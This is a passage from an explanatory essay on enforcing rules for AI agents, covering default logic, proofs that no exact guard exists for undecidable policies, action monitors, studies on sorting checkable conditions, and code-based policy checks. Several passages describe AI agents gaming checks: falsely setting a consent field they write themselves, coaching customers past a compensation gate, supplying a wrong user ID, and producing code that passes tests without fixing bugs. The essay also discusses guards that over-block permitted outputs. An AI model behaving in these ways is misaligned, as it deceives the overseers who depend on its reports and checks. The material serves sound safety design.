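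### Withdrawing a conclusion

Adding an approver to the records removes order 12 from the list of violations. Classical entailment never withdraws a conclusion when a premise is added, because the new premise can only rule out situations in which the old premises were true. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*.

Many medical and legal rules are non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion drawn from them. If Ana has an infection, "patients with this infection get penicillin" is a good reason to give it to her until somebody learns that she is allergic. In classical logic, "every infected patient gets penicillin" and "no allergic patient gets penicillin" contradict each other if any infected patient is allergic. Changing the first rule to "every infected patient without an allergy gets penicillin" removes the contradiction, but the reasoner then needs proof that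 Ana has no allergy, and that no other exception written into the rule applies to her.

Answer set programming (ASP), which Nair and colleagues used for airline and tax policies, handles this with a rule such as

give(X) ← infected(X), not allergic(X).

As *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains with the usual example of birds that fly unless they are penguins, "not" means that the program cannot derive something. To make this precise, *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives the standard definition of an *answer set*, which works like this:

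1. Replace the variables in the rules with constants in every possible way.
2. Choose a candidate set S of facts.
3. Delete every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in S. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
4. S is an answer set if it is a smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left.

Suppose the only recorded fact is infected(ana), and let S be the set {infected(ana), give(ana)}. Since allergic(ana) is not in S, step 3 leaves the rule "give(ana) if infected(ana)". S is the smallest set that satisfies this rule and the recorded fact, so it is an answer set and Ana gets penicillin. If we add the fact allergic(ana), every answer set must contain it, so step 3 deletes the rule and nothing supports give(ana).

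Exceptions can have exceptions. Doctors can sometimes desensitize an allergic patient so that penicillin is safe for a while. In ASP the rules become

- give(X) ← infected(X), not blocked(X)
- blocked(X) ← allergic(X), not desensitized(X)

*Defeasible logic* keeps each rule separate and adds priorities:

- r₁: an infected patient gets penicillin.
- r₂: an allergic patient does not get penicillin.
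- r₃: an infected patient who has been desensitized gets penicillin.
- r₂ overrides r₁, and r₃ overrides r₂.

The hospital can then add an exception without editing the old rules, much as legislators do when they write "notwithstanding section 5".

ASP also has a stronger negation, written −, for facts that the program can derive to be false. The difference matters when nobody has asked Ana about allergies:

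| On record | not allergic(ana) | −allergic(ana) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic | False | False |
| Ana is not allergic | True | True |
| Nothing | True | False |

A cautious hospital would use −allergic(X) in the rule for penicillin and keep "not" for exceptions that are rare or harmless.

A program can have several answer sets. If one rule gives penicillin unless the patient gets erythromycin, and another gives erythromycin unless the patient gets penicillin, there is one answer set for each drug. A safety check should normally require a conclusion to be in every answer set. It should also confirm that at least one answer set exists, because if there are none, as with a program containing only the rule "p if not p", every conclusion trivially meets that requirement.

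### Keeping exceptions decidable

To apply a default, a program has to establish that the exception does not follow. In full first-order logic, no program can list all the cases where something does not follow. With defaults added, a program can therefore no longer be sure of eventually finding every conclusion that does follow.

ASP stays decidable if its rules contain only constants and variables, because there are then finitely many possible facts and finitely many candidate sets to test. Once a program has replaced the variables with constants, deciding whether rules like the ones above have an answer set is NP-complete. Function symbols remove the guarantee of decidability. With a function s for "the next number", the constant 0 produces s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, and the rules can simulate a counter machine. Defeasible logic can require much less computation. Michael Maher proved in 2001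 that a program can compute all the conclusions of a standard version in linear time if the rules have no variables.

Combining defaults with a description logic requires a restriction like DL-safety to guarantee decidability. Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder showed in the 1990s that the combination can be undecidable if defaults apply to unnamed individuals, even when the description logic is decidable on its own. If defaults apply only to individuals named in the knowledge base, a program can compute every possible set of conclusions.

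### A test with language models

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a defeasible logic program helps language models apply rules with exceptions. The models read contracts, US tax law, clinical trial reports or the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, and judged whether a statement followed from the text or contradicted it. For contracts, a statement could also be neutral. Many statements were GPT-4o rewrites meant to test negation, "if… then" or "unless". One "unless" statement was that skin infection was the most common side effect in a trial unless anemia occurred more often.

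The system works in four steps:

1. The model picks out the relevant rules and extracts facts.
2. It writes them as a program for the reasoner ErgoAI, with exceptions and priorities.
3. The system discards any lines that do not compile and runs the queries.
4. The model reads the facts, the program and any answers, and gives the verdict.

The next table shows accuracies averaged over six models from 2024 and early 2025. "Best prompting" is whichever of the four ordinary prompting methods had the highest average on a given benchmark.

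| Benchmark | Statements | With "unless" | Best prompting | LOGicalThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1,000 | 314 | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Tax law | 261 | 89 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| Clinical trials | 200 | 49 | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Dungeons & Dragons | 149 | 49 | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Weaker models gained the most. Mistral 7B's score rose from 65% to 72% on tax law, while DeepSeek R1 gained only 0.1 points on contracts and did slightly worse on clinical trials than when it simply read the document.

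LOGicalThought improved accuracy less on exceptions ("unless" statements) than on "if… then" statements. Its largest gain over the strongest prompting method was 5.5 points on "unless" statements and 13.2 points on "if… then" statements. On contracts, its accuracy on "unless" statements was 0.8 points lower than that method's. Small differences on the two smaller benchmarks mean little, because with 49 statements and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error for one model is about 6 points.

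Some of the "unless" statements also don't test default reasoning. When the contract did not mention the exception, the correct label was "neutral", whereas a default reasoner would assume that the exception does not apply and keep the conclusion.

The language model gives the final verdict, which can differ from ErgoAI's answer, so the logic guarantees nothing about the result. Discarding lines that do not compile is also riskier here than in OWL, where a sound reasoner still derives only what follows from the full ontology after an axiom is dropped. If a defeasible program loses the line about allergies, the default about penicillin remains, and the program recommends the drug to an allergic patient.

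A line that compiles can still be wrong. In one of the published sample programs, the language model translated a tax clause about stepfathers and stepmothers into a rule about the children of a person's siblings. Alice is Charlie's child and Bob is Charlie's brother, so Alice is Bob's niece, but the rule makes her his stepmother.

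## Rules that depend on meaning, effect or judgement

The rules about payments and prescriptions were precise enough to write in a formal language, even if a language model sometimes translated them wrongly. Companies also want rules about what an output means or what it would do, such as "never write a program that deletes customer records". They often enforce these rules with guards. A guard can avoid letting forbidden outputs through by blocking everything, or avoid blocking permitted ones by passing everything, but it is hard to avoid both mistakes at once.

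### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove exactly when this is possible. They treat a policy as a set of strings, the forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always halts with "block" or "pass". It is

- *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output,
- *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and
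- *exact* if it does both.

Suppose a language model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and the right random choices. Then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides whether a string is forbidden, the guard can run that algorithm on each output.

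Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. A program can then decide whether any string w is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as w, so the program runs the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the output is w. This search always ends, because each run of the model ends and the model can produce every string. The program then gives that prompt and w to the guard, whose verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This works for every w, so the policy is decidable.

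Now suppose the policy is undecidable. For any guard, the same procedure still gives a verdict on every string. If only finitely many verdicts were wrong, a program could store a list of those strings and reverse the verdicts on them, which would decide the policy. So infinitely many verdicts are wrong. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it blocks infinitely many permitted ones. By the same reasoning, every permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

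The proof covers any program, so using a second language model as the guard makes no difference. Random choices don't help much either. If a guard makes random choices but always halts, a program can calculate the exact probability that it blocks a given output. If the guard were wrong less than half the time on every output, a program that blocked whenever that probability was above one half would be an exact guard. So for an undecidable policy, every such guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

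Amer and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are close to older results. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider showed in 2006 that a program can enforce a property of other programs by inspecting their text if and only if the property is decidable. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a broader claim, a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

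### Programs judged by what they do

Suppose the payments office wants to block a program Teller writes if and only if running it would delete a customer record. No guard can do this if Teller can write any program.

This is because, for any program M, we can write a new program that first simulates M running on its own text, without touching any records, and then deletes a record if the simulation ends. The new program deletes a record exactly when M halts on its own text. We could therefore use an exact guard to determine whether M halts on its own text, which no algorithm can do for every M. The argument requires only that the model can write every program of this form, not that it can produce every string.

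The argument about deleting records also works for any other policy that depends only on the actions programs perform, provided that the policy forbids some programs and permits others. This general result is a version of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.

A checker can eventually identify any harmful program by simulating it until it deletes a record. But no procedure can list all the harmless programs, because running it alongside the simulation would decide whether any given program is harmless, which is undecidable. This also limits what training can achieve. If a model never writes a harmful program, there must be infinitely many harmless programs it can't write. If it missed only finitely many, adding those to its outputs would give a list of all the harmless programs.

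Small changes to a policy can move it across the line:

| The guard must block exactly the outputs that… | Can it be exact? |
|---|---|
| contain a phrase from a banned list | Yes |
| are false statements of arithmetic | No |
| are false statements of arithmetic that use addition but not multiplication | Yes |
| are programs that ever delete a record | No |
| are programs that delete a record within their first million steps | Yes |
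| would lead a perfectly obedient reader to delete a record | No |

The policy about arithmetic is even harder than the one about programs because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic or all the false ones. The obedient reader in the last row carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People do not, so that row's result does not apply to messages that try to persuade someone.

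Linux, for example, has a guard that blocks some harmless programs. Users can run small programs, called eBPF programs, inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that a verifier must first prove each program safe and rejects any that fails a check. One correct program reads a number, adds 1 and returns the last binary digit. When this program is compiled without optimization, the verifier cannot prove that it reads from a valid address and rejects it for an invalid memory access.

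According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), developers have to learn how the verifier works internally and rewrite safe code to get it accepted. The paper attributes these rejections of safe code to limits on how large a program the verifier can analyze, conflicts between the verifier and the compiler, and bugs. These causes are separate from undecidability, so a guard can block many harmless programs even where the theorem does not force it to. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that mistakes in the verifier's logic can also let unsafe programs through, and that frequent changes to its large codebase make such mistakes hard to prevent.

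### What the theorem leaves open

Every deployed language model has a maximum output length, so its forbidden outputs form a finite set, and a guard that stores the whole set is exact. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can build this guard for every length, because such an algorithm would decide the policy. The set may also be far too large to store. The theorem does not rule out an efficient exact guard for a particular system.

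The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for a guard in ordinary use, because the infinitely many strings it misjudges can all be very rare. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Someone still has to determine which of these strings are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every finite set.

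A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the prompts. Amer and colleagues show that if a fraction α of uses are attacks, each attack has probability σ of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ. For example, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, a fifth of attacks succeed, and each success causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is at least $20 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else.

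They conclude that "the system must never output X" is a bad requirement when X depends on meaning or effect. They prefer a requirement that sets a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker. This is reasonable advice for anyone writing a contract or a regulation, since a supplier can test a system against a rate.

They also argue that blocking more is not automatically safer. A hospital's guard that blocked everything about fatal doses might block a warning that a prescription is dangerous. This is a real concern, but the theorem does not show how serious it is, because the infinitely many permitted strings that a sound guard must block could all be useless.

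### Stopping the action instead of judging the text

The office can avoid the problem with Teller's programs by running each program under a monitor that stops it just before it deletes a record. The monitor only has to recognize the program's next action, not predict its behavior.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is forbidden. For "never delete a record", the algorithm looks for a deletion in the sequence. The monitor prevents every deletion and never stops a program that would not have deleted a record, even though no guard could always determine from a program's text whether it would delete one. Dogwood's temporal policies also meet this condition.

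This works only if someone can list the forbidden actions, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop it. It fails when the harm is in the content of an ordinary action. Suppose the rule is "never send anyone a program that would delete records". Sending an email is normal for Teller, so the monitor has to judge the attachment before the email goes out, which is the same problem the guard had. If the recipient's computer also has a monitor, that monitor can stop the deletion when somebody runs the program.

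Amer and colleagues therefore favor controlling an agent's actions at the system boundary over judging the text that requests them. The gateway for Teller's refunds is an example of such a control.

### Rules without an exact meaning

All of this assumes that the policy is an exact set of strings. A financial regulator might require that "the disclosure is adequate", but nobody has defined the set of adequate disclosures. This problem differs from undecidability. Each program in the earlier example either deletes a record or does not, even though no single algorithm can determine which in every case. But two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a disclosure is adequate without either being mistaken.

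In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studies how to separate conditions that depend on meaning, effect or judgement from those that a fixed procedure can check. Rhodes calls the second kind "decidable", but notes that this is only an analogy with computability. "Checkable" is less confusing.

A single rule often combines a requirement that a program can check with one that takes judgement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If the firm uses a language model to check the deadline, it wastes a little money. The more serious mistake is to write a program that accepts any disclosure mentioning a conflict, because the firm then certifies compliance that nobody has assessed, and there may be no sign of the error.

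A person can sort the conditions in a short policy by hand, but this is impractical for an agent subject to thousands of regulations. A language model could do the sorting instead. Rhodes tested this by having four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) label each of 832 conditions as checkable or as needing judgement.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. On clear cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. The errors also went in different directions:

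| Model | Regulations: judgement conditions labeled checkable | Regulations: checkable conditions labeled judgement | Agent's rules: judgement conditions labeled checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

The last column covers 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a company could not rely on one test to pick the safest model. Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because they mention database fields, such as customer_consent_logged.

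One precaution is to accept the label "checkable" only when all four models agree. On the regulations, these unanimous labels were right 97% of the time, but they covered only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the agent's rules, all four models labelled 41 conditions checkable, and 34 of them (83%) were. Labelling every condition checkable would have been right 67% of the time, so requiring agreement was only a moderate improvement.

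Giving the models more detailed instructions, with worked examples, cut the share of conditions on which they disagreed from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA, but did not solve the problem. The shared label was right for only 58% of the 71 conditions on which they newly agreed, while labeling all of them "checkable" would have been right for 75%. A different set of equally correct examples raised the 58% to 76%. On the agent's rules, the models disagreed as often as before.

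### How far to trust the labels

The reference labels are the weakest part of the experiment. A language model assigned the labels for the regulations, so the 97% figure measures agreement with another model. The kappa figures do not have this problem, because they only compare the four models with each other.

For the agent's rules, Rhodes used the grading method recorded with each rule. Of the 24 conditions counted as needing judgement, 20 came from rules marked as needing both a check and a judgement. If we counted those 20 as checkable, at most four of the 41 unanimous labels could be wrong, and the 83% would rise to at least 90%. The figure therefore depends a lot on how we count rules that need both.

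Rhodes also had one person sort 53 complete FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was again low, from 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all four leaned toward caution instead of splitting in both directions. The four models are now old. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, which labeled 92% of the judgement conditions in the agent's rules as checkable, but a small model's result is little evidence about the best current models.

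### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's remedy, called COVER, treats a unanimous label as a nomination only. A language model writes the check that the condition seems to call for, and the system accepts the check if it passes four tests:

1. It does more than read the answer from a single field.
2. It reads only fields that the agent cannot write.
3. Changing the value of a field can change the result.
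4. Rewording the record does not change the result.

Any condition that fails goes to a judge. For example, an agent must not set customer_consent_logged to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. COVER rejects a program that checks this rule by reading the field, because the agent fills in the field itself and the program would only confirm that the agent claims to have consent.

Rhodes aimed to beat unanimity's precision with similar savings, and reports that COVER missed this target. On the agent's rules, COVER accepted 20 conditions and was right about 17 of them, or 85%. With so few conditions, that is not meaningfully different from unanimity's 83%, and COVER removed only 27% of the calls to a judge, against 56% for unanimity. One reason for the weak results is that a check can hide a judgement in one of its inputs. For example, a check might depend on whether "the agent gave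 restructuring advice", which a language model has to decide from the conversation. The model gives the same answer every time, so the check looks stable.

An earlier version accepted a check if it agreed with a language model acting as judge. Among conditions where the judge's verdict varied between cases, 67% of those the earlier version accepted were really checkable, compared with 62% of all such conditions. Agreement showed that a check matched the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

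Rhodes works at the company Confidential Core AI, but the paper does not read like an advertisement for its method. Its most useful suggestion is probably the test for fields that the agent can write, which a developer can apply on its own.

### How many rules a simple check can enforce

Rhodes studied rules near the boundary. To find out how common easy rules are, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined policies from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI agents. They looked for requirements that ordinary program code could enforce, and judged that 93 of 126, or 74%, qualified:

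| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |

Of the 93, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs, asking the user for confirmation or showing a fixed message. The other five require tracking earlier actions or the flow of information. For instance, one type of rule blocks every other tool until the user has logged in. A Dogwood policy could also do this.

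Most of the 33 remaining requirements concern style (such as staying neutral), forbid made-up information, prescribe the order of a conversation, or rely on common sense about what a customer meant.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without code for the enforceable requirements, keeping the full policy in every agent's prompt. For the medical assistant, they implemented only 23 of the 34, partly because they lacked the medical knowledge that others needed.

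| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents completed more tasks with the checks than without them. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent, which was tested on only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues think the checks help because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else.

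With the checks on, there were no violations, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The test did not count violations of the other requirements. One of the checks also has the weakness that Rhodes describes. To confirm that a customer owns a ticket, the airline's cancellation tool compares the owner's ID with a user ID that the model supplies. A confused or manipulated model could supply the owner's ID when somebody else makes the request. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

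The 74% was also measured on unusually precise rules, so the share for a real company's rules could be quite different. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% stated no rules. Another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks stated rules precise enough to verify, and two of the three policies in the table come from those seven. Hong and colleagues used language models to generate the requirements for the third, the medical policy.

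### Replacing a vague rule with a precise one

A company does not always have to enforce a vague rule exactly, because a precise substitute is sometimes good enough. For example, the airline's policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably recognize every explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

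The substitute is too strict, since it doesn't count "I want my money back for the hotel" as a request. But the customer can easily fix this by typing one word, and a customer who types that word has almost certainly asked for compensation. The airline will therefore rarely pay compensation that nobody requested. The agent could still get around the rule by telling customers what to type, so the airline would also have to forbid the agent from mentioning the word first, which a program can check too.

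Software testing is a case where the substitute fails. Maintainers want changes that fix a bug properly, but it is much easier to check whether a change passes the automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked at changes by AI agents that passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions. Many of the rejected ones had not fixed the underlying problem, and style was not the main issue.

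METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a guard that accepted every change passing the tests would have let in about as many bad changes as good ones. The tests are still useful for rejecting changes that fail them.

The two substitutes err in different directions. Almost everything that passes the compensation check also satisfies the original rule, so the check works like a sound guard and its mistakes are mostly unnecessary refusals. Code that passes the tests, however, may still contain the bug.

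The same distinction applies to "the disclosure is adequate". A program that looks for the words "risk" and "fee" would accept many inadequate disclosures. If a lawyer instead approves a fixed text for each product, the program only has to check that the agent sent the right text unchanged. The agent then cannot adapt the disclosure to an unusual customer, and the lawyer has to review the text again whenever the product changes.
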